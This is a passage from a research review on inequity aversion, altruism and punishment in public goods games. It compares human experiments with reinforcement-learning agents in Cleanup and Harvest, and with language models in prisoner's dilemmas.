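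Yet 59.6 percent of 47 cooperators punished defectors when this could not narrow the gap, compared with 68.5 percent of 73 when it could. This difference could easily be due to chance. Those who punished took about the same amount from a defector in both versions, 8.0 and 8.3 tokens on average, although it cost them 2.5 times as much when they could not narrow the gap. Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive is retaliation, the desire to harm someone who has behaved unfairly.

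Cheung criticizes the version of this experiment with stronger punishment because a token took more from a cooperator than from a defector, which may have distorted how defectors chose their targets. This doesn't affect the main result, which comes from the version where every token took exactly one.

The unequal prices also made it possible to test whether players compare themselves only with the group's average or total. A player who did so would punish whoever was cheapest to punish, which here meant the cooperators. Of the 73 cooperators, 45 punished only defectors, so such preferences describe most of them poorly.

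Payoff gaps did matter to the defectors. Of 47 defectors, 19 paid to punish other defectors when this put them further ahead of their target, but only 1 of 46 did so when punishing could not put them further ahead. The 19 seem to have wanted a larger gap, which in Fehr and Schmidt's terms means a negative β.

More recently, Kamei and Tabero had teams of three students discuss each decision in a chat window. Teams punished more when they talked about another team's low contribution or expressed emotions such as anger. This suggests that people punish partly out of emotion and not only from a calculation about how to deter free-riders, but the anger could be about being behind as well as about being cheated.

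Falk and colleagues ran the most direct of these tests, and their result implies that many people have a motive that α can't represent. This limits what we can infer about artificial agents from experiments with people. A person who wants to retaliate may punish even at c = 1, while an inequity-averse agent won't punish when c is above the limit in Proposition 5, or once it has caught up. Such agents will therefore be weaker enforcers than people when c is high. In Cleanup and Harvest, c is 0.02, and by the one-round formula a lone agent in a group of five would need an α of only about 0.09 to use the fining beam.

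### Leaving punishment to others

If punishment makes a free-rider contribute, everyone else in the five-player game gains 5 per round, including those who paid nothing toward the punishment. Deterrence is therefore also a public good, and a player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others is free-riding on it. An unconditional altruist does this too, because it contributes everything in the first stage but lets others pay for punishment in the second.

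In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, the lone enforcer with α = 5, grouped with three selfish players who contribute and one who does not, pays 2.5 to take 12.5 from the free-rider. Both end up with 17.5, while the three bystanders keep their 20. If the punishment makes the free-rider contribute in the next round, the enforcer gains 5, twice what it paid, so even a selfish player might punish if nobody else would. But each bystander also gains 5 without paying anything, so it would rather wait for someone else to punish.

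People who punish may also do worse than people who withdraw cooperation. *Winners don't punish* describes an experiment in which the most successful players responded to defection by defecting, while the least successful paid to punish. If a designer repeatedly copies the agents that earn the most from the environment, agents that punish will become less common than those that don't for as long as there are free-riders to punish. Once the threat of punishment deters free-riding, both kinds of agent earn the same.

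Aversion to being ahead helps enforcers share the work. In the group with four enforcers, one that takes one unit less from the free-rider saves 0.2 but loses 0.2 in utility by falling further behind the free-rider. It also loses 0.12 by getting ahead of the other three enforcers, so it is better off doing its share. Without aversion to being ahead (β = 0), it would be indifferent between doing its share and doing slightly less.

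A lone enforcer has no such partners, and it also dislikes being behind the bystanders. Fehr and Schmidt prove that an enforcer would not want to take less from the free-rider, but they don't check whether it would also want to take something from the others. After punishing the free-rider, the agent with α = 5 is 2.5 behind each of the three bystanders, and by the formula, it gains as much from taking a unit from one of them as from taking a unit from the free-rider. Its best move is to pay 10 to take 20 from the free-rider and 10 from each bystander. All five players then have 10, as if nobody had contributed. The selfish player would still rather contribute and get 25, so the threat still deters it. But if that player refuses anyway, perhaps because it is still exploring, three players who contributed everything lose half of their payoff.

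## When a payoff gap does not show who is free-riding

The three bystanders in that example had contributed everything, and the enforcer fined them only because they ended up with more than it did. Aversion to being behind depends on payoffs, so it defends against free-riders only when agents get ahead by free-riding.

In the public goods game that Fehr and Schmidt analyze, nothing else can put a player ahead before punishment starts. To see why, suppose that players could differ in their endowments and marginal returns. Player B's lead over player A would then be

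B's lead = (A's contribution − B's contribution) + (B's endowment − A's endowment) + (B's marginal return − A's marginal return) × total contributions

With equal endowments and returns, the last two terms are zero, and the lead equals the difference in contributions. Every player also sees the others' payoffs, which don't depend on chance. So an agent that responds to payoff gaps in this game is responding to free-riding.

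A payoff gap no longer shows who is free-riding once one player starts out richer. In the five-player game with m = 0.5, let one player start with 20 units instead of 10, and let all five contribute 10. The rich player ends up with 35 and the others with 25, the same gap of 10 that a free-rider would create. Agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 would stop contributing. If four of them could punish at a cost of 0.2 per unit, each would take about 2.63 from the rich player, the same amount as from a free-rider. Unequal starting amounts can also hide a free-rider. If four players start with 20 and contribute 10, while the fifth starts with 10 and contributes nothing, all five end up with 30 and there is no gap.

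People may respond to inherited leads too. In *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) had 320 people play a single round in groups of four, then let them pay to punish one another. In some groups, everyone started with 240 units. In others, the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. In the unequal groups, people spent about three more units on punishing a low contributor for every 100 units the low contributor had. This pattern disappeared when a tax had already redistributed some of the money. The researchers had not planned this analysis. They also counted anyone who gave less than the group average as a low contributor, which could include a member who started with 43 and gave it all. A questionnaire measure of inequality aversion did not predict who punished free-riders.

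### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

*Fairness over Equality* tests what happens when learning agents are unequal by design. In Coins, one of its two games, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by collecting only its own color. The other game is a ten-agent Harvest in which the beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it.

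Each game has one version with unequal rewards and one with unequal abilities:

- In Coins with unequal rewards, one agent gets 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. Losing a coin to the other agent costs the low-reward agent 1 and the high-reward agent 3.
- In Harvest with unequal rewards, an apple is worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five.
- In Coins with unequal abilities, one agent's thefts make only its own color appear for the next 25 steps.
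- In Harvest with unequal abilities, five agents have a wider beam.

The researchers confirmed that all four versions are still social dilemmas. They then trained selfish agents, inequity-averse agents, and agents with McKee and colleagues' target angle of 45°, which penalizes an agent for being above or below the others' average.

In Coins with unequal rewards, the selfish agents picked up every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. Inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation, especially from the high-reward agent. The preference works against cooperation here because it penalizes the agents even when both collect only their own coins, since one then earns three times as much as the other. The low-reward agent can shrink this gap by stealing a coin, which earns it 0.5 and reduces the other agent's reward by 3.

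Harvest with unequal rewards went worse. The inequity-averse low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty for being behind. With their settings (α = 3, and running sums that fade by about 11 percent per step), if all ten agents ate equally many apples, a low-reward agent's penalty would be at least 30 times its reward from eating. Eating would still reduce the penalty, though, because every apple the agent eats narrows its gap with five others. Most likely, this large penalty, which depends mainly on what others eat, obscured the effect of the agent's own actions while it was learning.

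Agents with the 45° target kept moving and earned more, but their beams hit high-reward agents more often than low-reward ones. Both types fired equally often, so the researchers infer that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward ones, which had done nothing except eat apples that were worth more to them. This fits the formula, under which a low-reward agent that eats as much as everyone else has an actual angle of about 65° and can lower it by reducing the others' average. If everyone eats equally often, removing a high-reward agent for 25 steps lowers that average three times as much as removing a low-reward one.

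Both preferences had beaten selfish learning in the ordinary version of Harvest at the same settings, so the inequality probably caused these failures. Unequal abilities did less damage. With the wider beams, inequity-averse agents still did better than selfish ones, but the differences between the two types of agent grew.

### Rescaling each agent's rewards

The repair in *Fairness over Equality* starts from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the traitor serves five years and the partner three. The traitor has the worse raw outcome, even though five years is the best the traitor could have had and three is the worst the partner could have had.

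The researchers therefore place each agent's running sum of rewards within that agent's own range:

rescaled sum = (running sum now − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

Two agents that eat at the same pace then come out about equal, even if one gets three times as much per apple. The second change multiplies each agent's preference weights and is meant to hold agents with more influence to a stricter standard. In Harvest, for example, the multiplier was 6 for inequity-averse agents with valuable apples or wide beams and 4 for the rest. Under the third change, agents no longer see everyone's rewards at all times. Instead, they exchange figures with the agents in view and pass on the latest ones they have heard about the others.

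With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster. In Harvest with unequal rewards, both types of agent gathered apples and fired less. Agents with the 45° target no longer hit high-reward agents more than low-reward ones. Agents with the changes also cooperated more in the two games with unequal abilities.

The experiments changed all three things at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one contributed. The designer also has to set the multipliers in advance, which requires knowing who has the advantage, and that isn't always obvious. When selfish agents played Coins with unequal abilities, the agent with the special ability earned less than the ordinary one, because the ordinary agent collected most of the extra coins. In the inequity-averse version, the ordinary agent has the larger multiplier,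 13.5 against 8.

Rescaling can also hide free-riding. Suppose a free-rider has earned 30 in every round of the public goods game and a contributor has earned 20. Both are at the top of their own range, so there is no gap between their rescaled sums. This probably mattered little in these experiments, where agents tried many kinds of behavior during training, but it could matter with a partner that has never contributed.

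### A cooperator who is briefly ahead

Agents can get the same total reward and still be unequal at any given moment. Suppose two agents play Harvest with the fining beam, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Both cooperate by never taking the last apples in a patch. Both dislike being behind, with α = 5, but don't mind being ahead, and their running sums of reward fade by 10 percent per step.

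On step 1, an apple grows next to the first agent, which eats it. The next apple will grow next to the second agent on step 6. If the second agent waits, its shortfall over the five steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1, for a total penalty of 20.5. If it fires on step 2, it loses only 6, made up of a penalty of 5 for step 1 and 1 for the beam, and then it is ahead. So it fires, and the group loses 51 units, even though the second agent would have had an apple of its own five steps after the first. Any α above about 0.32 makes firing the better choice. The first agent is now 48 behind, which gives it a much stronger reason to fire back.

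Hughes and colleagues describe agents averse to being behind as punishing defectors at the time of the offense. Eating an apple triggers the penalty, and each apple raises the eater's running sum by 1, whether it was the last in its patch or one of many. Timing can mislead in the other direction in Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than it is.

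People also pay to change incomes that came about by chance. In an experiment by Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009), a computer gave each member of a group of four a random sum, and the members could then pay to reduce one another's incomes. There was no free-riding to punish, because nobody had been asked to contribute. *Egalitarian motives in humans*, by Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, found that people paid both to reduce and to increase others' incomes when there was no cooperation to encourage. According to Scientific American's *Robin Hoods*, nearly 70 percent of the players reduced someone's income at least once. Johnson and colleagues also report that people with a stronger preference for equality were more willing to punish free-riders. Andersson and colleagues, who measured the preference with a questionnaire instead of a game, found no such link. If a preference for equality does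 drive both behaviors, people who punish free-riders because of it will sometimes punish people who were merely lucky.

### Gains that others can't see

A free-rider that hides its gains can escape an envy-based response. If the free-rider in the five-player game makes its payoff of 30 look like the contributors' 20, agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 see no gap and keep contributing. They then subsidize the free-rider as an altruist would, though they don't want to.

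Where agents punish, hiding part of the lead can be enough to make free-riding profitable. The four enforcers together take about 1.05 units for every unit of lead they can see. If the free-rider hides 6 units of its 10-unit lead, they take about 4.2, which leaves it with 25.8. It would have earned 25 by contributing, so it earns more by free-riding even though the enforcers punish it every time. It breaks even when it hides a little more than half of its lead.

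Hiding the gains in some rounds has a similar effect. Sousa distinguishes uncertainty about whether anyone sees an action from uncertainty about whether a punishment takes effect, but varies only the second. A selfish learner has no reason to treat the two differently, because it learns from how often refusing leads to a loss.

The local version in *Fairness over Equality* is vulnerable to this kind of deception because agents learn one another's rewards through communication. The experiments did not include an agent that reported false rewards.

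Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see what the others observe and do during training. The agent uses a model of its own rewards, rather than the others' reports, to estimate what they earned, so a free-rider can't fool it by lying. The estimate is reliable only if the rewarding event is visible in what the agent sees of the other, resembles something the agent has experienced, and is worth about the same to both. A free-rider that profits from something its observed behavior doesn't show would still go undetected.

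Accurate estimates of past rewards are not always enough either. In Cleanup, five inequity-averse agents that also used forecasts of future rewards collected about 1,350 apples when they could see the whole map, but none when each saw only a 15-by-15 window. Their estimates of past rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The forecasts were wrong because each agent judged another's prospects from a view of part of the map that it might never have had itself. It then responded to payoff gaps that didn't exist. Agents with access to the true rewards also collected no apples when they used such forecasts, compared with 573 when they didn't.

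When apples are worth different amounts to different agents, an agent that estimates others' rewards from its own will get them wrong, but the error may help. In the unequal version of Harvest, a low-reward agent would count a neighbor's apple as 0.5, the same as its own, so it would see no gap between agents that eat equally often. Mohamed and colleagues tried something similar in Cleanup, where two of the five agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 when agents used their own estimates and 117 when they saw the true rewards. The two versions also differed in other ways, including the forecasts, so the estimates may not explain the difference. Under every preference tested, the agents that valued apples more earned about twice as much as the others.

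### People who punish high contributors

Herrmann and colleagues ran public goods experiments with 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played in fixed groups under much the same rules as Fehr and Gächter's students. Players had equal endowments and saw one another's contributions, so a payoff gap did show who had given less. Even so, people punished others who had given as much as they had or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment.

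Cities differed only slightly in how heavily people punished those who gave less, but they differed greatly in antisocial punishment. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of them, although the evidence was weak in some. In the other five, any change could easily be due to chance.

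One reason may be that antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. In the five-player game, a free-rider who loses 10.5 to punishment ends up with 19.5. A contributor earns 25, but if it takes the same loss in more than about half of the rounds, it does better to stop contributing. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found that punishing low contributors raised their later contributions least in the cities with the most antisocial punishment.

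Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, examined whether envy could motivate antisocial punishment. Fehr and Schmidt's formula allows for such punishment, as the lone enforcer who fines bystanders shows, but only if the punisher is not among the group's top earners before punishment and the target is richer than the punisher. Taking money from someone who earned no more than the punisher would only widen a gap.

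The table combines Herrmann and colleagues' contribution figures for five of the cities with Thöni's analysis of the same data. The fourth and fifth columns show the average amount taken from people who had given at least as much as the punisher.

| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Taken by top earners | Taken by others | Antisocial punishers who punished no free-rider |
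|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 93% |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 2.34 | 1.02 | 74% |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 3.81 | 3.23 | 68% |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.03 | 0.86 | 86% |

In 14 of the 16 cities, top earners punished antisocially more than others did. If envy were the motive, the fourth column would contain only zeros. Across all the cities, about three quarters of the cases involved no punishment of anyone who had given less, so envy can explain at most the remaining quarter.

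Revenge is a more likely motive. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished antisocially more after someone had punished them in the previous round, and this effect was clear in seven of the cities. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences has no such motives, so in a game like this one it would probably punish fewer cooperators than people do.

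### What altruism avoids, and what that costs

An unconditional altruist can't accuse the wrong agent because it never accuses anyone, whether a neighbor's lead comes from luck, ability or free-riding.

But it also spares real free-riders. In the five-player game, the group earns 15 less per round by subsidizing the free-rider than it would if enforcers deterred the free-rider, while mistakenly punishing a cooperator who is 10 ahead reduces the group's earnings by about 13. With one potential free-rider, enforcement therefore leaves the group better off as long as mistakes happen less than about once per round and the threat still deters free-riding. With no potential free-rider, mistakes reduce earnings without any benefit to offset them. Mistakes also do far more damage in Harvest, where a single hit destroys 51 units.

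A free-rider can still deceive an altruist into contributing by exaggerating its own gains. An altruist with w = 0.2 normally contributes nothing, because its w is below the threshold of 0.25, but it starts to contribute if it believes that each unit in the pot brings the free-rider more than 1, instead of the true 0.5. Hiding the gains would have the opposite effect, since an altruist with w = 0.3 would stop contributing if it couldn't see the free-rider benefit.

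## What happened when each kind of agent met selfish ones

In the five-player examples, the free-rider refuses to contribute by assumption. To test how well a preference protects a group, an experimenter has to put a selfish learner in the group, give it time to adapt, and record its return, the others' returns and the collective return. The experimenter also needs the same figures for a uniform group, in which another agent with the preference replaces the selfish learner.

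Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. In the five-player game, the selfish learner earns 30 among altruists but only 10 among inequity-averse agents that withdraw. Withdrawing also leaves those agents with 10 each instead of 20.

The selfish agent also has to be able to learn, because no threat can deter a partner programmed to defect forever. Such a partner can still show whether an agent subsidizes a defector or withdraws.

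*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) runs the whole test for pairs of agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer's pairs of prosocial and selfish learners also fit the design, but in their games a selfish partner gains by cooperating. Hughes and colleagues put selfish learners in groups of five but report results only for the group as a whole, so their conclusions about exploitation are partly inference. The tests with language models described below use partners that follow a script or an instruction, so they can only suggest how a selfish learner would fare.

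### Selfish learners in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues ran the first test of inequity aversion with agents that learn through deep neural networks. They trained groups of five in both games and varied how many members were averse either to being ahead or to being behind. The rest were selfish learners. Groups with only selfish learners did badly in both games.

| Preference | Cleanup | Harvest |
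|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Large improvement, but only if most of the group has it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one of the five has it |

When all five agents in Cleanup disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return without relying on fines. This cooperation disappeared when the group had too many selfish learners. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the agents who dislike being ahead are "quite exploitable."

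That word may describe the wrong failure. If the agents had kept cleaning while selfish learners ate the apples, the apples would have kept growing and the collective return would have stayed fairly high, as it does when altruists subsidize a free-rider. A low collective return suggests that the agents stopped cleaning or never learned to. A shortage of potential cleaners probably wasn't the problem, since two were enough for the uniform group. This looks more like withdrawal than subsidy, but we can't be sure without each agent's own return.

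A simple model in the paper's appendix helps explain why most of the group needs the preference. Suppose that in the short run a defector gets d and a cooperator gets less, c. A defector that dislikes being ahead pays a penalty for its lead of d − c over each cooperator, so its subjective reward is

d − β × (share of cooperators) × (d − c)

This is below c, the reward for cooperating, only if β times the share of cooperators is above 1. With more selfish learners, there are fewer agents to feel guilty toward.

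In a single round, β would therefore have to be above 1 for cooperating to be worthwhile, but running sums count the same lead on many steps, so a smaller β can be enough. With the best-performing β of 0.05, sums that fade by 3 percent per step would give an effective weight of about 1.7, so cooperating would be worthwhile once 60 percent of the group cooperated. If the sums faded by more than 5 percent per step, cooperating would never be worthwhile in this model.

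In Harvest, by contrast, one agent averse to being behind changed the behavior of the four selfish learners around it by fining those that overate. The group ate more apples, kept finding them later in the episode, and had a higher collective return even after the fines. The one-round theory also allows for a lone enforcer here, because firing the fining beam takes so little reward from the agent that fires it.

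Each hit cancels out 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation as "grossly inefficient" because huge amounts were lost to fines. They don't report how the enforcer's earnings compared with those of the four selfish learners, so we can't tell from their results whether policing benefited the agent that did it.

### What a fine can teach

Hughes and colleagues attribute the same preference's failure in Cleanup to a difference in what the two games require of a cooperator. In Harvest, a cooperator only has to leave some apples alone, and an agent that is fined immediately after eating too many becomes less likely to eat in that situation again.

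In Cleanup, a cooperator must clean the river for no immediate reward. A fined agent can learn that staying in the orchard lowers its reward, and perhaps try something else, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. The agent could respond just as well by avoiding whoever fined it.

Aversion to being ahead has the opposite strengths. An agent that has eaten more than its companions can shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others, and the agent learns this fairly quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, the size of the lead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes constantly, so the penalty is a poor indicator of whether the agent has just harmed the patch.

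Hughes and colleagues also argue that what agents learn first matters. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat everything, so one that dislikes being behind has plenty of overeaters to fine from the start. In Cleanup, the researchers argue, the earliest behavior already includes some cooperation. Aversion to being ahead can build on that cooperation, but policing never develops.

They also tested both preferences where nobody could free-ride, in small games for two agents in separate rooms. In one game, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other room. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones did, although this could only lower their own reward from the environment. A selfish partner could therefore collect apples from such an agent by having fewer. In another game, one agent had half as many apples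 as its neighbor and could press a button to destroy the neighbor's apples. Agents averse to being behind did so, although they gained nothing from it.

### Pairs of learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues' 2023 experiments are much simpler, but they show what each agent earns. Two agents play 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Both agents learn at the same time, choosing at random at first and gradually relying more on what has worked. Each sees only what both did in the previous round. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times.

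These payoffs are those of a two-player public goods game with m = 2/3, so an altruist cooperates if w is at least 0.5. The experiment included a selfish learner and five others:

- A utilitarian agent, whose reward is the sum of both payoffs. This is unconditional altruism with w = 1.
- An equality-seeking agent, whose reward is 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs as a share of their sum.
- A norm-following agent, which loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.
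- A kind agent, which gains 5 whenever it cooperates.
- A mixed agent, whose reward gives equal weight to equality and kindness.

The equality-seeking agent is more extreme than one with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences because its reward has no term for its own payoff. It gets a reward of 1 for making the same move as its partner and 0.4 for making the other move, so it does best by doing whatever it expects its partner to do.

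Cooperating always raises the utilitarian agent's reward by 1, because it raises the total either from 5 to 6 or from 4 to 5. The table shows the payoffs per round that result from each pair's behavior at the end of training.

| Partner's preference | Partner gets | Selfish learner gets | Total | Each gets when paired with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
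| Norm-following | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Kind | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Equality-seeking | 2 | 2 | 4 | about 2.5 |

Against the utilitarian agent, the selfish learner defected and the utilitarian cooperated in all 100 runs. The selfish learner earned 1 more than each agent in a pair of utilitarians, and its partner earned 2 less. The equality-seeking agent and the selfish learner ended in mutual defection in all 100 runs, so the selfish learner earned no more than it would have with another selfish agent. The equality-seeking agent protected itself, but the pair earned 1 less in total than the utilitarian and the selfish learner.

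The last column shows the drawback of this protection. Two equality-seeking agents ended in mutual defection in half of the runs, because they are as satisfied with an equal split of a bad outcome as with an equal split of a good one. The 2.5 figure assumes they cooperated in the other half.

Equality-seeking agents also exploited cooperative partners in 15 to 20 percent of the runs, which their reward gives them no reason to do. According to the appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), these agents had not finished learning. After 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000, they cooperated with the utilitarian, norm-following and kind agents in every run.

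The mixed agent was meant to combine kindness with self-protection, but at equal weights it was kind without protecting itself. It began to resist exploitation only when equality had more than 80 percent of the weight, and by then it acted just like the equality-seeking agent.

### How good was the selfish learner?

The selfish learner never learned to cooperate in response to the equality-seeking agent's withdrawal. We should check whether any partner could have taught it to cooperate before concluding that withdrawal can't have this effect.

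In the appendix, the selfish learner played against tit for tat, a fixed strategy that repeats whatever its partner did in the previous round. Steady cooperation would have earned the learner 3 per round, while steady defection earned it 2 after the first round. Cooperation was also worth more after discounting. With the learner's discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30, while defecting forever is worth 22 (4 in the first round plus 18 from all later ones). Yet it learned to defect in 100 percent of the runs. A learner that doesn't learn to cooperate with a perfectly predictable partner is unlikely to do so with an equality-seeking agent that is still learning.

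The utilitarian and selfish learners also missed opportunities to cooperate in two other games that Tennant and colleagues tested. In their version of the Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate, and a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, so a selfish player should cooperate with an altruist. The selfish learner always did so when its partner was programmed to cooperate. When its partner was a utilitarian that was also learning, the two cooperated in little more than half of the runs. The utilitarian acted almost at random early in training, so the selfish learner had probably learned to avoid the risk of cooperating before its partner became reliable.

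In their Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, much as in Cleanup when nobody cleans. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 4 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 5. A selfish player does best by defecting against someone who always cooperates, but the selfish agent here cooperated with utilitarian agents in over 40 percent of runs and exploited them in 56 or 57 percent.

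Withdrawing from a defector works differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma because it also hurts the agent that withdraws. Against a partner programmed to defect, the equality-seeking agent defected every time and got 1, when it could have had 2 by cooperating. Defecting lowered its own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 4. A selfish player that learned to expect this would cooperate, but this partner was programmed to defect regardless.

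The outcome also depends on how the learner explores. When two selfish learners chose at random 5 percent of the time throughout, instead of starting out entirely at random, they ended in mutual defection in only a third of the runs. In the rest, one exploited the other. A designer who tests a preference against such a learner could easily mistake the learner's failure for a strong defense.

### When agents choose their partners

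Unlike agents in a pair, members of a larger group can often avoid each other. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had 16 agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw what every other agent had done in its last game, then chose one to play for a single round. Being exploited hurt a cooperator more under these payoffs than before. A lone cooperator got 0 and the defector 4, while two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each.

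The populations had nine types of agent: the selfish learner, the utilitarian, equality-seeking, norm-following and kind agents, and four antisocial types, such as an aggressive agent that gains reward by defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others, so every population had at least one selfish learner. The experiment shows how selfish learners behave in different populations, but it can't show how much they harm the other agents because there was no comparison group without them.

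In most populations, the selfish learner defected nearly all the time. It cooperated more among utilitarians at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10 percent in the second half of training. It kept cooperating nearly 40 percent of the time only among equality-seeking agents. Those agents cooperated at about the same rate, and Tennant and colleagues believe this drove the selfish learner to do the same.

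This is the best evidence in these experiments that withdrawal can change a selfish learner's behavior. If equality-seeking agents tend to match what a partner did last, an agent that has just cooperated is likely to receive more cooperation in its next game. That was also true with tit for tat in the earlier study, but the selfish learner there never learned this. In this study, the selfish learner could also attract partners by cooperating, and it trained for longer, so either difference may explain the change.

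But the population with an equality-seeking majority cooperated less than those with utilitarian, kind or norm-following majorities. By the end, about 70 percent of moves were cooperative where most agents were utilitarian or kind, and about 60 percent where most followed the norm. The equality-seeking agents defected together about as often as they cooperated together. They did avoid exploitation, and the lower payoff in each pair was among the highest of all nine populations, alongside those with utilitarian or kind majorities.

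The norm-following agents produced the worst result. They receive a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, but no penalty for anything they do against a defector. They therefore learned that the safest way to keep the norm is to play with defectors. They picked aggressive partners, mostly cooperated with them, and earned less from the game than any other type. The antisocial agents they picked did especially well.

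The selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more from the game than the prosocial ones. Partner choice gave altruists a way to avoid free-riders, and Tennant and colleagues found that many agents in the kind-majority population eventually learned to avoid defectors. But agents chose partners to increase their own reward, and neither the norm-following agent's reward nor the kind agent's included a penalty for being exploited.

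### Language models told to be helpful

The agents described so far learned from rewards alone. Researchers can also give a language model a description of the game and a character to play, and see what it does. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method to simulate a small band of hunter-gatherers, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Agents lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants or by hunting, which is more dangerous but easier in a team. They can also talk, give health to one another, rob, fight and reproduce.

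Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who share their moral concern, kin-focused agents help only their family, and selfish agents help nobody. Children inherit their parents' type. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
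|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, food was plentiful and every agent could see the others' types. Kin-focused agents took advantage of the universal agents' help, free-rode on the group's efforts and put the surplus into their own children. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself without outsiders. When the researchers repeated the baseline with two other language models, kin-focused agents again dominated in most runs.

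When moral types were hidden, the universal agents survived in all four runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging others. Reciprocal agents had to work out from behavior whom to help, and sometimes lost an ally by mistaking a cooperative agent for a selfish one. Universal agents made no such judgments, and other agents could not mistake them for another type.

Four runs are too few to establish this. If the universal agents still had their 50 percent chance of surviving from the baseline, they would survive all four runs about 6 percent of the time. The explanation also fits the other settings less well than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They count limited time to talk as another case in which judging others uses up scarce resources, but in that setting the reciprocal agents survived in three runs and the universal agents in two.

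Selfish agents had survivors in only 4 of the 20 runs, but this is weak evidence of how well unconditional helpers resist exploitation. By definition, selfish agents do not care for their children, and children start with so little health that they usually need care to survive. A selfish agent could therefore do very well by exploiting others and still leave no descendants. Helping also benefits the helper in this world in a way that it doesn't in the public goods game, because a helper that joins a hunt gets a share of the meat. Finally, every run began with selfish and kin-focused agents, so there is no run with only helpers for comparison.

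### Language models facing a partner that always defects

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine language models, all now more than a year old, in repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The partner either always cooperated or always defected, and neither player could punish. The researchers described each game either neutrally or as a moral choice, such as two firms deciding whether to respect their users' privacy, and gave the models no explicit goal.

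All nine models cooperated more when the description had a moral side, but their cooperation rates ranged from 7.9 to 76.3 percent. Backmann and colleagues also report how often each model's move matched its partner's previous one. Half of the partners always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that ignored its partner would match 50 percent of the time. We can use each model's cooperation rate and match rate to estimate how it treated each kind of partner.

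| Model | Cooperation overall | With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | about 79% | about 74% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | about 76% | about 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | about 82% | about 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | about 55% | about 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | about 26% | about 5% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 8% | about 14% | about 2% |

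GPT-4o-mini behaved much like an unconditional altruist, cooperating almost as often with a defector as with a cooperator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet withdrew from defectors and mostly cooperated with cooperators. Qwen-3 mostly defected against both, which made it a free-rider when its partner cooperated. None of these models had a known social preference in its reward, so they resemble agents with such preferences only in their behavior.

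A moral description can also make a model easier to exploit. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with defectors about 8 percent of the time under the neutral description and 30 percent under the moral ones.

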